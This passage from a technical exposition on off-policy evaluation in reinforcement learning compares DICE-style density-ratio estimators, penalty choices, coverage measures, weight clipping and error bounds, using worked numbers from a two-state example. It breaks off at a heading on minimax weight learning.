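### Why anyone adds penalties

L is linear in ν and in ζ, which makes it hard to optimise. The simplest function of this type is xy, minimised over x and maximised over y. A simultaneous gradient step of size η moves (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which multiplies the squared distance from the solution at the origin by 1 + η², so the iterates spiral outwards. Subtracting a small multiple of y² adds curvature, and with small steps the iterates then spiral inwards.

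The textbook way to add curvature is the augmented Lagrangian method, which penalises the squared violation of a constraint. Such a penalty is zero at the solution and cannot move it. Here, however, the constraints contain averages over next states, and squaring them brings back the double-sampling problem. Yang and colleagues therefore consider penalties on the values of ν and ζ themselves. Their full objective is

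(1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] + λ + E_D[ζ(s,a)(α_R·r + γν(s′,a′) − ν(s,a) − λ)] + α_ν E_D[f₁(ν)] − α_ζ E_D[f₂(ζ)],

where f₁ and f₂ are convex functions, α_ν and α_ζ set the strength of the penalties, and α_R is 1 or 0 depending on whether the reward takes part in training. The number λ is the multiplier for the constraint E_D[ζ] = 1. One may also restrict ζ to non-negative values. In the numerical examples below, both penalties are half squares, ½ν² and ½ζ².

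### A penalty on the weights

Suppose α_ζ is positive and α_ν is zero. The new term does not contain ν, so minimising over ν still sends the objective to minus infinity for every ζ that violates the flow equation. The only candidate left is again the true ratio, w. The penalty adds the constant −α_ζ E_D[f₂(w)] to the optimal value but does not change the optimal weights, however large α_ζ is.

The penalty shifts ν instead. Setting the derivative with respect to ζ to zero gives

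ν*(s,a) = α_R·r(s,a) − α_ζ f₂′(w(s,a)) + γ E[ν*(s′,a′)].

So ν* is the action-value function of an altered reward, which is reduced for pairs that are rare in the data. In the two-state example, Q is (0.5, 1, 2, 1.5) and DualDICE's ν was (3, 6, 2, 3). With α_R = 1 and α_ζ = 0.1, the new ν* is Q minus a tenth of DualDICE's ν, or (0.2, 0.4, 1.8, 1.2), while the weights stay at (0, 5, 1, 0). The optimal value of the whole objective also differs from ρ(π), since it equals ρ(π) − α_ζ E_D[f₂(w)], which is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

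Including the reward does not change ζ in this case. With α_R = 0, ν* is −0.1 times DualDICE's function, and the weights are the same.

### A penalty on ν

Now let α_ν be positive and α_ζ zero. The function ν can no longer grow without cost, so it cannot enforce the flow equation absolutely. Let e(s,a) be the visits that the equation requires at a pair minus the weighted data share ζ·d^D. With the half square, the best response is ν = −e/(α_ν d^D), and substituting it leaves a problem in ζ alone:

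maximise α_R E_D[ζ·r] − (1/2α_ν) Σ_(s,a) e(s,a)²/d^D(s,a).

The hard constraint has become a squared penalty. When the reward is included, ζ can increase the objective by violating the flow equation slightly, because a small violation adds reward in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows only with its square. Yang and colleagues show that ν* is exactly Q, but the weights are those of a process in which an additional α_ν d^D·f₁′(Q) visits begin at each state-action pair.

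For α_ν = 0.1, the two-state example gives weights of (0.05, 5.25, 1.45, 0.15), which average 1.28 instead of 1. The weight at (B,stay), where the reward is, rises by almost half, and the estimated value is 0.74 instead of 0.5. For the half square, the excess in the estimated value is α_ν E_D[Q²], here 0.1 × 2.4, so it depends on the scale of the reward.

When α_R = 0, a violation e only adds squared cost, so the minimum is at e = 0 and the weights are exactly w. This requires the penalty f₁ to be smallest at ν = 0, so that it does not move ν from its optimum, ν* = 0. The common summary that penalising ν biases the weights therefore holds only when the reward is in the objective. In that case, the weights are balanced only if ν stays at Q, and the penalty pulls ν away from Q.

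Penalising both functions biases the weights even without the reward, because the flow equation becomes a soft constraint and the penalty on ζ can then pull the weights towards zero. With half squares and α_R = 0, only the product α_ν·α_ζ matters. A product of 0.01 lowers the weight at (A,move) from 5 to 4.88, and a product of 1 lowers it to 1.95. In *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) accepted this bias because using both penalties made training much more stable. Their agent was still collecting data, so its policy and dataset changed throughout training. They also dropped the starting-state term, because the policy often picked starting actions unlike any in the data and ν fell to extreme values there. Neither compromise is necessary in principle for a fixed policy and a fixed dataset with good coverage.

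### Constraints that the true weights already satisfy

The true ratio is never negative and averages to one. When γ is below 1 and the flow equation holds exactly, adding the constraint ζ ≥ 0 or E_D[ζ] = 1 therefore leaves the optimal weights unchanged. The constraints keep ζ in a sensible range during training, and Yang and colleagues found that both made training more stable.

The same constraints change the solution when the weights are already biased. In the example with α_ν = 0.1 and the reward included, adding the normalisation constraint gives an optimal λ of 0.7, which subtracts a constant from ν and brings its average over the data to zero. The excess in the estimated value falls from α_ν E_D[Q²] to α_ν times the variance of Q under the data, and the estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.544. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the bias. The weight at (A,stay) is now −0.09,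 so a positivity constraint would change the solution again.

Constraining ζ to be positive can also distort ν. At any state-action pair where the optimal ζ is zero, the constraint absorbs part of the Bellman error, so ν need not satisfy the Bellman equation. This is harmless if the target policy never visits the pair. But a strong penalty on ν can push ζ to zero at a pair the policy does visit, and then the value computed from ν is wrong as well.

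### Three estimates of the value

There are three ways to estimate ρ(π) from a trained pair (ν, ζ). The first averages ν over starting state-action pairs, giving (1−γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)] + λ. The second weights the recorded rewards by ζ, giving E_D[ζ·r]. The third evaluates the Lagrangian with the reward included and the penalties left out. The table gives all three estimates for the two-state example, where the true value is 0.5, using a half-square penalty of strength 0.1 and neither extra constraint.

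| Penalty on | Reward in training | From ν | From ζ | From the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ζ | no | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ν | yes | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| ν | no | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Yang and colleagues consider the eight combinations with exactly one penalty, on ν or ζ, with or without the reward and with or without positivity. They prove that the estimate from ζ is asymptotically unbiased in six of them, and the estimate from ν in only one, which penalises ν, includes the reward and allows ζ to be negative. Adding positivity to that combination can bias all three estimates.

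The Lagrangian estimate looks like the safest choice. Since L is linear in ζ and equals ρ(π) whenever ζ = w, its error is

L(ν,ζ) − ρ(π) = E_D[(ζ − w)(r + γν(s′,a′) − ν(s,a))].

This is the average product of the error in the weights and the Bellman error of ν. It is zero if either function is right, which makes the estimator doubly robust. Double robustness helps less when both functions are wrong, as they usually are after training neural networks on finite data. A large Bellman error then multiplies the error in the weights, while the simple weighted average, E_D[ζ·r], does not involve ν. Yang and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason the weighted average did better in their experiments.

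### What changes when ν is restricted

The argument that a penalty on ζ is harmless depends on ν being able to detect any violation of the flow equation, which is why Yang and colleagues state their theorem without function approximation. If ν is restricted to a smaller class, several weight functions may satisfy all the constraints it imposes, and a penalty on ζ then selects among them.

If the only test functions in the two-state example are multiples of Q, the flow equation reduces to the single constraint E_D[ζ·r] = 0.5. The weights that minimise the half-square penalty under this constraint are (0, 0, 0.83, 0.83), which are far from the true weights (0, 5, 1, 0) but give the correct value. If the test functions are only constants and the reward is left out of training, the penalty is minimised by a weight of 1 everywhere, and the estimate is the raw average reward, 0.6. Restricting ν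 therefore causes little error in the value estimate if its class contains Q, but can cause a large error if it does not.

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, build their method on this fact. Minimax weight learning chooses the ζ that minimises the worst flow violation over a class of test functions. They aim only for a class that contains Q. They point out that if Q is the only test function, even a constant weight is enough, equal to ρ(π) divided by the average recorded reward (0.5/0.6 in the example).

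Yang and colleagues show that if ν and ζ are linear in the same features and the equations have a solution, every unbiased combination without the extra constraints gives the same estimate as LSTDQ, an older algorithm that fits a linear value function by solving a system of equations. The choice of penalty then affects only how training reaches that estimate.

### Where the published methods fit

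Minimax weight learning is the Lagrangian with no reward and no penalty. DualDICE adds a penalty on ζ. AlgaeDICE has the same penalty and also includes the reward, because its purpose is to improve a policy and not just to evaluate one. In the basic version of AlgaeDICE, the conjugate f* eliminates ζ and leaves a minimisation over ν alone:

(1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] + α_ζ E_D[f*((r + γE[ν(s′,a′)] − ν(s,a))/α_ζ)].

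For a fixed policy, the weights implied by the solution are exact. When the policy varies too, the search compares policies by the minimum, ρ(π) − α_ζ E_D[f(w)], so the penalty affects which policy is chosen. The average over next states is inside f* in this version, so the double-sampling bias returns unless ζ is kept as a separate function. Nachum and colleagues accepted this bias in their continuous-control experiments, using a single recorded next state.

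*GenDICE* penalises ν and requires ζ to be non-negative and to average to one. *GradientDICE* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) still requires ζ to average to one but allows it to be negative.

| Method | Penalty on ζ | Penalty on ν | Reward in training | ζ ≥ 0 | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax weight learning | no | no | no | no | no |
| DualDICE | yes | no | no | no | no |
| AlgaeDICE | yes | no | yes | no | no |
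| GenDICE | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| GradientDICE | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yang and colleagues' preferred version | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

All six methods have the true ratio as their optimal ζ when ν and ζ are unrestricted and γ is below 1. The two methods that penalise ν leave out the reward to avoid the bias that the penalty would otherwise cause. The entry for GenDICE is slightly simplified because its actual penalty on ν includes a factor of ζ, which is the source of the method's main theoretical difficulty.

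### The undiscounted case

For tasks that run indefinitely, the quantity of interest is often the average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. The occupancy measure becomes the policy's long-run distribution, and the flow equation loses its starting term:

d(s′,a′) = Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) T(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′).

If d solves the flow equation, so does any multiple of d, including zero. The equation alone determines only the proportions between the weights. In the two-state example, the target policy eventually reaches B and stays there, its average reward is 1, and the true weights are (0, 0, 2, 0). But (0, 0, 2c, 0) also solves the equation for every c, and it gives an estimated value of c.

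The constraint E_D[ζ] = 1 fixes the scale of ζ. It is redundant when γ < 1, because a constant test function already enforces it through the starting term. That term has a factor of 1−γ, so it is zero at γ = 1 and the constraint is needed. Its multiplier λ is then the average reward. In the undiscounted value program, the constraint on ν is ν(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ + E[ν(s′,a′)], which determines ν only up to an added constant.

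*GenDICE* minimises an f-divergence between two distributions. The first is the weighted data, ζ·d^D, and the second is what the flow equation produces from it, which is the starting visits plus the weighted data pushed one step forward. GenDICE adds the normalisation as a quadratic penalty, (κ/2)(E_D[ζ] − 1)². Any positive κ is enough, because the true ratio makes both the divergence and the penalty zero. Quadratic penalties normally enforce a constraint only in the limit of infinite κ, and a large κ makes the gradients noisy. The method needs only a sample of transitions from a Markov chain, so its experiments also include ranking web pages from a sample of links.

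### Positivity and the convex-concave structure

The proof that GenDICE finds w requires the divergence to be non-negative. This holds for any two probability distributions, but GenDICE replaces the constraint that the weighted data add up to one with a penalty, so the total may differ from one during training. Zhang and colleagues show that the divergence can then be negative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is negative if one argument exceeds the other everywhere. In the running example with γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, making all the true weights 10% larger gives an objective of about −0.043, which is better than the zero that the true weights achieve.

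GenDICE uses the χ²-divergence, which is Σ e(s,a)²/(ζ(s,a)·d^D(s,a)), with e as before. It cannot be negative as long as ζ is positive, whatever the total. It can be negative if some weights are negative, so GenDICE has to enforce positivity by passing the output of the network for ζ through a square, an exponential or a similar function.

Zhang and colleagues object to this step. GenDICE's objective is convex in ζ and concave in the functions over which it is maximised, and algorithms with convergence guarantees exist for such problems. If ζ = θ² and training adjusts θ, the objective may no longer be convex in θ, even if every pair has its own parameter. Without the square, however, the proof that the minimum is w no longer applies. Their example has one state and two actions, with γ = 1 and a target policy that matches the data, so both true weights are 1. At θ = 0, with the critic at zero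 and the normalisation variable at −1, every derivative vanishes, so exact gradient steps leave both weights at zero. This happens because the derivative of θ² is 2θ, which at zero cancels the gradient that would otherwise raise the weights.

This point is unstable, since any small nonzero θ grows under the same gradients, and noise in the data would probably push θ away from zero. The example proves that GenDICE lacks a convergence guarantee, but not that it usually gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues also consider other ways to enforce positivity. Projecting the weights back after each step takes a lot of computation when there are many states, because the number of constraints grows with the number of states. Dividing by the sum of the weights usually makes the objective non-convex again.

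Their remedy is to change the denominator. GradientDICE minimises

½ Σ_(s,a) e(s,a)²/d^D(s,a) + (κ/2)(E_D[ζ] − 1)².

The data shares are positive whatever the sign of ζ, so the objective is never negative and no positivity constraint is needed. The objective is zero only at w. For γ below 1, this is because the flow equation has a unique solution. For γ = 1, if every pair can reach every other, all solutions are multiples of one another by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, and the normalisation picks out the right multiple. A half-square penalty on ν produced the same squared term above, with the reward left out. Training can use single next states because the critic's values at them enter the objective linearly. If ν and ζ are linear in given features, the problem is convex-concave in the parameters, and Zhang and colleagues prove that their updates converge under standard conditions on the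 features and step sizes.

The proof does not extend to neural networks, with or without a positive output. Even with linear features, γ = 1 requires an extra penalty (ξ/2)‖θ‖² on the parameters θ of ζ, and this biases the answer. In the one-state example with κ = 1, both weights equal 1/(1 + 2ξ), which is 0.83 for ξ = 0.1 and 0.998 for ξ = 0.001. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias disappears as ξ goes to zero if the features can represent w and meet further conditions, one of which is restrictive but holds when every pair has its own parameter. For γ = 1 and features that cannot represent w, they leave open what the target solution should be.

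The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with GradientDICE improving stability more than final accuracy. On a 13-state chain with six discount factors, GradientDICE ended with a smaller error in the weights than GenDICE in four cases when each state-action pair had its own parameter, and in five with linear features. Its learning curves were steadier in every case. On a simulated robot arm with neural networks, the two methods had similar final errors. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rates by comparing the results with the true weights or the true value, neither of which is available to someone with only a fixed dataset.

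## Coverage, weight bounds and clipping

The methods described so far all have the true ratio w as their solution, if w exists. The dataset and the target policy determine whether w exists and how large it gets, so changing the objective cannot affect either.

Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, point out that the ratio can be unbounded even in a simple queue. Let the state be the number of people waiting, and suppose that the policy affects how quickly people arrive. In the standard model, the long-run probability of finding s people in the queue is (1−u)u^s, where the load u is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If the data come from a system with load 0.5, the ratio for a target policy with a different load is easy to work out:

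| Load under the target policy | Ratio at queue length s | Largest ratio | Average squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 × 0.8^s | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 × 1.2^s | no limit | 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 × 1.6^s | no limit | infinite |

At load 0.6, the ratio grows without limit as the queue gets longer, but long queues are so rare in the data that the average square of the ratio stays small. At load 0.8, they are not rare enough to keep it small. The ratio is also undefined in states that the target policy reaches but the data do not include. This happens if the recorded system turned people away once ten were waiting and the new one does not.

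Chen and colleagues call an unbounded ratio "thin overlap" and a missing one "support non-coverage". With thin overlap, more data eventually give the right answer, though perhaps slowly. Without coverage, the data are compatible with a range of values, and more data of the same kind don't narrow that range.

### The largest ratio and the average squared ratio

Two numbers summarise how well a dataset covers a policy. One is the largest ratio,

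C_π = max over (s,a) of w(s,a),

which some papers call the concentrability coefficient. The other is the second moment E_D[w²]. In the two-state example, with w = (0, 5, 1, 0) and data shares (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1), they are 5 and 3.

Both numbers convert an error measured on the data into an error under the target policy. For a function g that is never negative, such as a squared error,

E_π[g] = E_D[w·g] ≤ C_π E_D[g].

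For a g of either sign, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[g]| ≤ √(E_D[w²] · E_D[g²]).

So the second moment is enough to control an average error under the target policy, while C_π also controls the mean squared error. The second moment also limits sampling noise. If the weights are known and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the weighted average reward over n independent records is at most √(E_D[w²]/n), which is about 0.017 for 10,000 records in the example.

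The second moment E_D[w²] equals E_π[w], the average ratio over the target policy's own visits, so it is never larger than the maximum ratio C_π, as Jiang and Xie note. It can be far smaller. Suppose one state-action pair makes up a thousandth of the target policy's visits but only a millionth of the data, and the two distributions otherwise agree. Then C_π is 1,000, but E_D[w²] is only about 2.

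The same inequalities apply to methods that learn a value function f instead of weights. The error in the value computed from f is the average Bellman error of f under d^π, so it is at most √(C_π) times the root mean squared Bellman error on the data. The second moment can replace C_π in this bound. But an accurate estimate of ρ(π) does not imply that f is accurate at individual state-action pairs. Jiang and Xie require a bound on the squared errors for that, under an occupancy measure that starts from the states of interest.

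Analysts usually have to assume a value for C_π because computing it requires the unknown d^π. A stricter assumption avoids d^π by requiring a minimum data share at every state-action pair. In the example the smallest share is 0.1, so no policy's ratio can exceed 10. This bound is always at least the number of pairs, because the smallest share is at most one divided by that number, whereas C_π can stay small even in a very large state space.

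### Bounds on the whole weight class

C_π describes only the true ratio, but an algorithm that learns weights compares many candidates, and chance patterns in the data can make a bad one look good. A guarantee must rule this out for every candidate at once, so error theorems for saddle-point methods usually depend on C_W, the largest weight that any function in the class assigns to any state-action pair.

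Because the class has to contain w, C_W is at least C_π, and it is often much larger. In the two-state example, the class of all non-negative weights that average to one includes a function that puts weight 10 on (B,move) and 0 everywhere else, so C_W = 10 even though the true ratio never exceeds 5. With a million equally frequent pairs, the same class would have C_W equal to a million, even for a target policy whose ratio never exceeds 2. Using smoother functions or capping the model's output can reduce C_W, but if the cap is below C_π, the class no longer contains the true ratio.

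### Effective weights

The true ratio can also be larger than the task requires. Let e_f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[f(s′,a′)] − f(s,a) be the Bellman error of a candidate value function f. To correct the value computed from f, the weights ζ need only satisfy

E_D[ζ·e_f] = E_π[e_f]

for every f under consideration. Call any such ζ an effective weight. The true ratio is one, if it exists, but there may be others with much smaller values.

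Suppose that all the Bellman errors are linear in a feature vector φ(s,a). The condition then holds whenever E_D[ζφ] = E_π[φ], which is just one equation per feature. With Σ_D = E_D[φφᵀ], the solution with the smallest second moment is

ζ_φ(s,a) = E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ(s,a), with E_D[ζ_φ²] = E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_π[φ].

Jiang and Xie give the last expression as a coverage measure for linear features. It can be finite when C_π is infinite, because the data only have to cover one direction in feature space, that of the target policy's average feature vector. For squared errors they use a stricter measure, the largest value of E_π[(uᵀφ)²]/E_D[(uᵀφ)²] over all directions u, which requires the data to cover every direction that the target policy visits.

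Suppose that the Bellman errors in the two-state example depend only on the action. Moves make up 20% of the records and stays 80%, while the target policy splits its discounted time equally between the two. The effective weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for moves and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for stays. Their second moment is 1.56 instead of 3, and the measure for squared errors is 2.5 instead of 5. The same weights would work even if every recorded move had taken place in B, although w would then not exist.

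But effective weights are correct only for the Bellman errors they were built for. Averaging the recorded rewards with these weights gives 0.56 instead of 0.5. Reweighting rewards amounts to choosing f = 0, whose Bellman error is the reward itself, and in this example the reward depends on the state.

### Clipping the weights after estimation

The simplest way to limit large weights is to replace ζ with min(ζ, c) for some cap c. This reduces variance and introduces bias. If the weights are exact, clipping changes the estimate by −E_D[max(w − c, 0)·r], so the size of the bias depends on the rewards at the state-action pairs where the cap applies.

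With a cap of 2, the weights in the example become (0, 2, 1, 0), and their variance falls from 2 to 0.41. The estimated value is still 0.5, because clipping changes only the weight of (A,move), which has no reward. But the average weight drops to 0.7, and dividing by it to restore an average of one gives an estimate of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, which is further from the true value than the raw average reward of 0.6. If the reward were 1 in A and 0 in B, the true value would again be 0.5, but clipping would give 0.2, and renormalising would raise that only to 0.29.

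### Truncation combined with a value function

Mehrabi and Wager reduce the bias by clipping the weights in a doubly robust estimator, where the weights multiply Bellman errors instead of rewards. Their truncated doubly robust estimator is

(1−γ) E[f(s₀,a₀)] + average of min(ω(s), τ) × π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) × (r + γf(s′,a′) − f(s,a)),

where ω is an estimate of the ratio of state frequencies and f an estimate of Q. If f is exact, double robustness means that clipping introduces no bias. If f is only roughly right, clipping loses part of a small correction. Suppose f is correct in the two-state example except that it gives (A,move) a value of 0.8 instead of 1. Then f alone gives 0.4, the full correction adds 0.1 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a correction with the whole weight capped at 2 adds 0.04, for an estimate of 0.44.

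The estimator caps only the state ratio, so it needs known action probabilities and a bound on the policy correction. The other main assumption is weak overlap, which limits how often large ratios occur. For some δ > 0, the share of the data with ω(s) ≥ x must be at most a constant times x^−(1+δ). For the queue with load 0.8, δ is about 0.47.

The best cap increases with the length T of the recorded trajectory. When δ is below 1, a cap of τ gives a variance of order τ^(1−δ)/T and a squared bias of order τ^(−2δ). They are equal at τ = T^(1/(1+δ)), where the mean squared error is of order T^(−2δ/(1+δ)). For the queue with load 0.8, a hundred times as much data would reduce the typical error by a factor of about 4.4, instead of the usual 10. When δ exceeds 1, the second moment is finite and the mean squared error is of order 1/T, as with a bounded ratio. If the estimates of f and ω are accurate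 enough, the errors are also approximately normal in large samples, with the smallest achievable asymptotic variance. All these rates have an added term, the product of the mean squared errors of the estimates of f and the ratio.

For estimates of long-run average reward, Mehrabi and Wager show that weak overlap holds with δ = 1/(ζt₀) if the policy correction never exceeds e^ζ and the influence of the starting state fades like e^(−t/t₀) under both policies. If the policy correction is at most 2 and t₀ = 1, δ is 1.44 and the usual rate applies. With the same bound and t₀ = 10, δ is 0.14 and the mean squared error shrinks only like T^(−0.25). An earlier lower bound by Hu and Wager shows that no estimator can improve on these rates for all problems of this kind, apart from a logarithmic factor when δ is exactly 1.

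In one simulation, the agent moves along a chain of 20 states, and one of the two actions always sends it back to the start. The target policy never takes that action, while the data policy takes it 80% of the time. The ratio is technically bounded, but it reaches 5^19, or about 19 trillion, at the last state. Truncation gave a much lower mean squared error at every trajectory length from 500 to 62,500 steps. It also helped in a queue whose ratio is unbounded. In a third experiment, with 500 steps of data, bias and variance without truncation grew as the target policy's queues got longer, and both were much lower with truncation.

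Both estimators used the exact ratio in all these experiments, so the results measure the effect of clipping but not how well one can learn the weights. With this ratio, the unclipped estimator is unbiased in theory. The bias measured over 5,000 runs probably arose because the very large weights needed to make the average correct are too rare to occur in most runs.

### Clipping inside the flow recursion

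The density ratio exists only if the data cover every state-action pair that the target policy visits. Without that coverage, an algorithm will still output weights, but capping them does not make them correct. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (Huang, Chen and Jiang, 2023) instead estimates a quantity that exists for every dataset.

The recursively clipped occupancy is defined for tasks with a fixed number of steps H and is computed one step at a time. At each step, the current state occupancy is capped at C_x times the fraction of the data in that state, and the target policy's action probabilities are capped at C_a times the data policy's. The transition probabilities are then applied to the capped values to get the next state occupancy. Anything above a cap is dropped, so the later visits that would have followed from it are lost too.

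The same idea applies to the discounted two-state example, with a single cap of 2 on the weights. The pair (A,move) should have an occupancy of 0.5, but the cap limits it to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The occupancy x of (B,stay) then satisfies x = 0.5 × (0.2 + x), which gives x = 0.2. Its weight is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| Treatment | Weight at (A,move) | Weight at (B,stay) | Average weight | Estimated value |
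|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Capped at 2 afterwards | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Capped, then renormalised | 2.86 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Capped inside the recursion | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The estimate of 0.2 is far too low, but it is a valid lower bound because the clipped occupancy never exceeds the true one and no reward is negative. Capping exact weights afterwards gives a tighter lower bound, but it requires a good estimate of w, whereas the recursion does not. With either method, renormalising means the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

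Huang and colleagues estimate this target with an algorithm called FORC (fitted occupancy iteration with clipping). For any data distribution, the total absolute difference between the estimated and the clipped state occupancy is at most ε at every step, with high probability. The number of episodes required is of order

d·H·(Σ_h C_x C_a)²/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, so doubling all the state caps quadruples it. Here d is the number of features in a "low-rank" model, where each transition probability is an inner product of features of the current pair and features of the next state. The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the next-state features and the data policy's action probabilities.

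The remaining error is the occupancy that clipping removed. It is zero if the true ratios stay within the caps at every step, and otherwise it is at most the sum of the amounts removed at each step. A slightly wrong cap has a limited effect, because the missing occupancy changes at most in proportion to the change in the cap. When Huang and colleagues' exploration algorithm uses FORC to collect new data, bounding this one-sided loss separately from the estimation error gives a polynomial final bound. Bounding the total error directly would multiply the bound by 1+d at every step, so it would grow exponentially.

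### Stopping where the data end

van der Laan and Kallus carry the idea over to discounted problems without a fixed horizon. Their coverage-stopped version of fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE) estimates the discounted occupancy that the target policy accumulates before it first reaches a pair outside the data. Unlike Huang and colleagues' clipped occupancy, this target includes every visit up to that point, however large the ratio.

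Let T now be the time of the first uncovered pair, and let ρ_stop be the value with all rewards from time T onwards set to zero. The discounted occupancy lost by stopping is E[γ^T]. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, it follows that

ρ_stop + r_min E[γ^T] ≤ ρ(π) ≤ ρ_stop + r_max E[γ^T].

If the two-state data contained no record of (B,stay), the policy would stop at T = 1. The lost occupancy would be 0.5 and ρ_stop would be 0, so the interval for rewards between 0 and 1 would run from 0 to 0.5, with the true value at its upper end. Without (A,move), the policy would stop immediately, and the interval would run from 0 to 1 and exclude no possible value. The lost occupancy rises with the discount factor. If the first gap comes after five steps, it is 3% for γ = 0.5 and 95% for γ = 0.99.

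The algorithm repeats two fits. A classifier marks the pairs whose updated weight would exceed a cap, which include all pairs without data. The next fit of the weights drops the visits arriving at marked pairs and uses the cap as the weight at any marked pairs that the data contain. One minus the average fitted weight then estimates how much of the occupancy is missing. Compared with the uncapped target, the cap itself adds an error of at most

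E_D[max(w_stop − c, 0)]/(1−γ),

where w_stop is the ratio for the stopped occupancy. The division by 1−γ accounts for the later visits that disappear with each clipped one. In the two-state example with full coverage and a cap of 2, the bound is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, exactly the amount missing from the last row of the table.

The finite-sample guarantee allows the cap to grow with the logarithm of the sample size, but its conditions are demanding. The class of classifiers must contain a good approximation to the correct marking for every candidate weight function, and large ratios must be exponentially rare. The ratio must also be positive throughout the data, which is not true in the two-state example because the target policy never visits two of the four recorded pairs.

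van der Laan and Kallus tested the method on problems where the data covered between none and all of the contexts. With 10,000 records and incomplete coverage, the median error of its weights was 0.032, compared with 0.626 for ordinary FORE weights clipped at 20 afterwards and 1.154 for ordinary FORE without clipping. The median errors in the value were 0.0067, 0.124 and 0.315. With full coverage, the stopped and ordinary versions had nearly the same error in the weights. The experiment measured all errors against the stopped occupancy, which the other two methods do not try to estimate. It therefore shows that clipping afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping, but not that the stopped value is closer to the policy's true value.

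### Narrower bounds from smoothness

The interval above requires no assumption about rewards outside the data except their range, and further assumptions can narrow it. Chen and colleagues describe a result by Khan and colleagues, who assume that expected outcomes are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they differ between two points by at most a constant L times the distance between them. Data near the edge of the covered region then limit the expected outcomes just beyond it. Two linear programs compute the lowest and highest contributions of the uncovered region that are consistent with this limit. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that the same assumptions cannot give a narrower interval, and the estimates converge at the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

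In a one-step problem, suppose the target policy chooses uncovered actions 20% of the time, and each is at distance 0.1 from a covered action with an average reward of 0.6. With L = 1, the missing rewards must average between 0.5 and 0.7, so the interval for the policy's value has a width of 0.04. Knowing only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would give a width of 0.2. But the narrower interval is guaranteed only if L = 1 holds for the uncovered actions, which the data cannot confirm. In problems with many steps, it is also uncertain where the policy goes after leaving the data, and Chen and colleagues list bounds for whole trajectories as an open problem.

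## Error bounds for weights learned against a critic

Even exact weights leave some error, because the value estimate is an average over a finite sample. With n independent records, the weighted average reward has a standard error of √(Var_D(w·r)/n). In the two-state example, w·r is 1 at (B,stay), which makes up half the data, and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 0.25, so 100 records give a standard error of 0.05. If the reward of 1 were at (A,move) instead, the policy's value would still be 0.5, but w·r would be 5 in a tenth of the records and 0 in the rest, which would raise the variance to 2.25 and the standard error to 0.15.

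Learning the weights introduces additional errors. The chosen functions may be unable to represent the true ratio, training may stop short of the optimum, and chance patterns in the sample may lead to the wrong weights.

### DualDICE's error theorem

Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error of DualDICE's value estimate, for the version with f(x) = ½x², by a sum with one term for each of these problems:

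E[(estimate − ρ(π))²] = O(ε_approx + ε_opt + 1/√n), up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes coverage, a ratio of at most C, and bounded rewards. Its proof treats the records as independent but extends to a single long trajectory that mixes quickly.

The approximation error ε_approx depends on how closely the function class for ν can approximate the ideal ν* and how closely the class for ζ can approximate the Bellman residual of the fitted ν. It also includes the mean squared gap between the fitted weights and the sampled residuals ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′). If the environment is random and each state-action pair occurs only once in the data, each sampled residual contains the noise of a single next state, so this gap stays positive however many records there are. The bound can then level off above zero even if the estimate converges.

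The optimisation error ε_opt measures how far the trained functions are from the exact saddle point of the sample objective. If ν and ζ are linear in fixed features, the error shrinks like 1/T after T steps of stochastic gradient descent, and exponentially fast with SVRG, a variance-reduced method. For neural networks, Nachum and colleagues leave the size of the error as an open problem.

The term 1/√n is the statistical error, and its form follows from the shape of the objective. If ν has the Bellman residual x, then

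J(ν) − J(ν*) = ½ E_D[(x − w)²].

Suppose that the sample objective differs from the true one by at most ε for every ν and ζ in the two classes. Leaving approximation error aside, the ν that minimises the sample objective has a true objective within 2ε of the minimum, so its mean squared weight error is at most 4ε. Since ε is of order 1/√n, so is this bound, and the corresponding bound on the root-mean-square error is of order n^(−1/4). The objective is flat near its minimum, where an error of 0.1 in every weight raises it by only 0.005, so sampling noise of that size can hide the error.

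At this rate, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Going from 100 records to 10,000 reduces the bound by a factor of about 3, while the standard error with known weights falls by a factor of 10. The constants are also large. The proof limits the contribution of one record to the objective by

C²(1+γ)/(1−γ) + C² + C,

which is 105 in the two-state example, where the value itself lies between 0 and 1.

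However, DualDICE's error can be far below the theorem's upper limit. When each pair has its own parameter, the method solves the flow equation exactly, using each pair's share of the recorded data. If only 8 of 100 records are of (A,move), the learned weight there is 0.5/0.08 = 6.25 instead of 5, which makes up for the shortage. Because nothing in the example is random, the estimate is exactly 0.5 whenever the sample includes both pairs that the target policy visits. The estimate from the true weights is less accurate, with a standard error of 0.05.

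### Minimax weight learning

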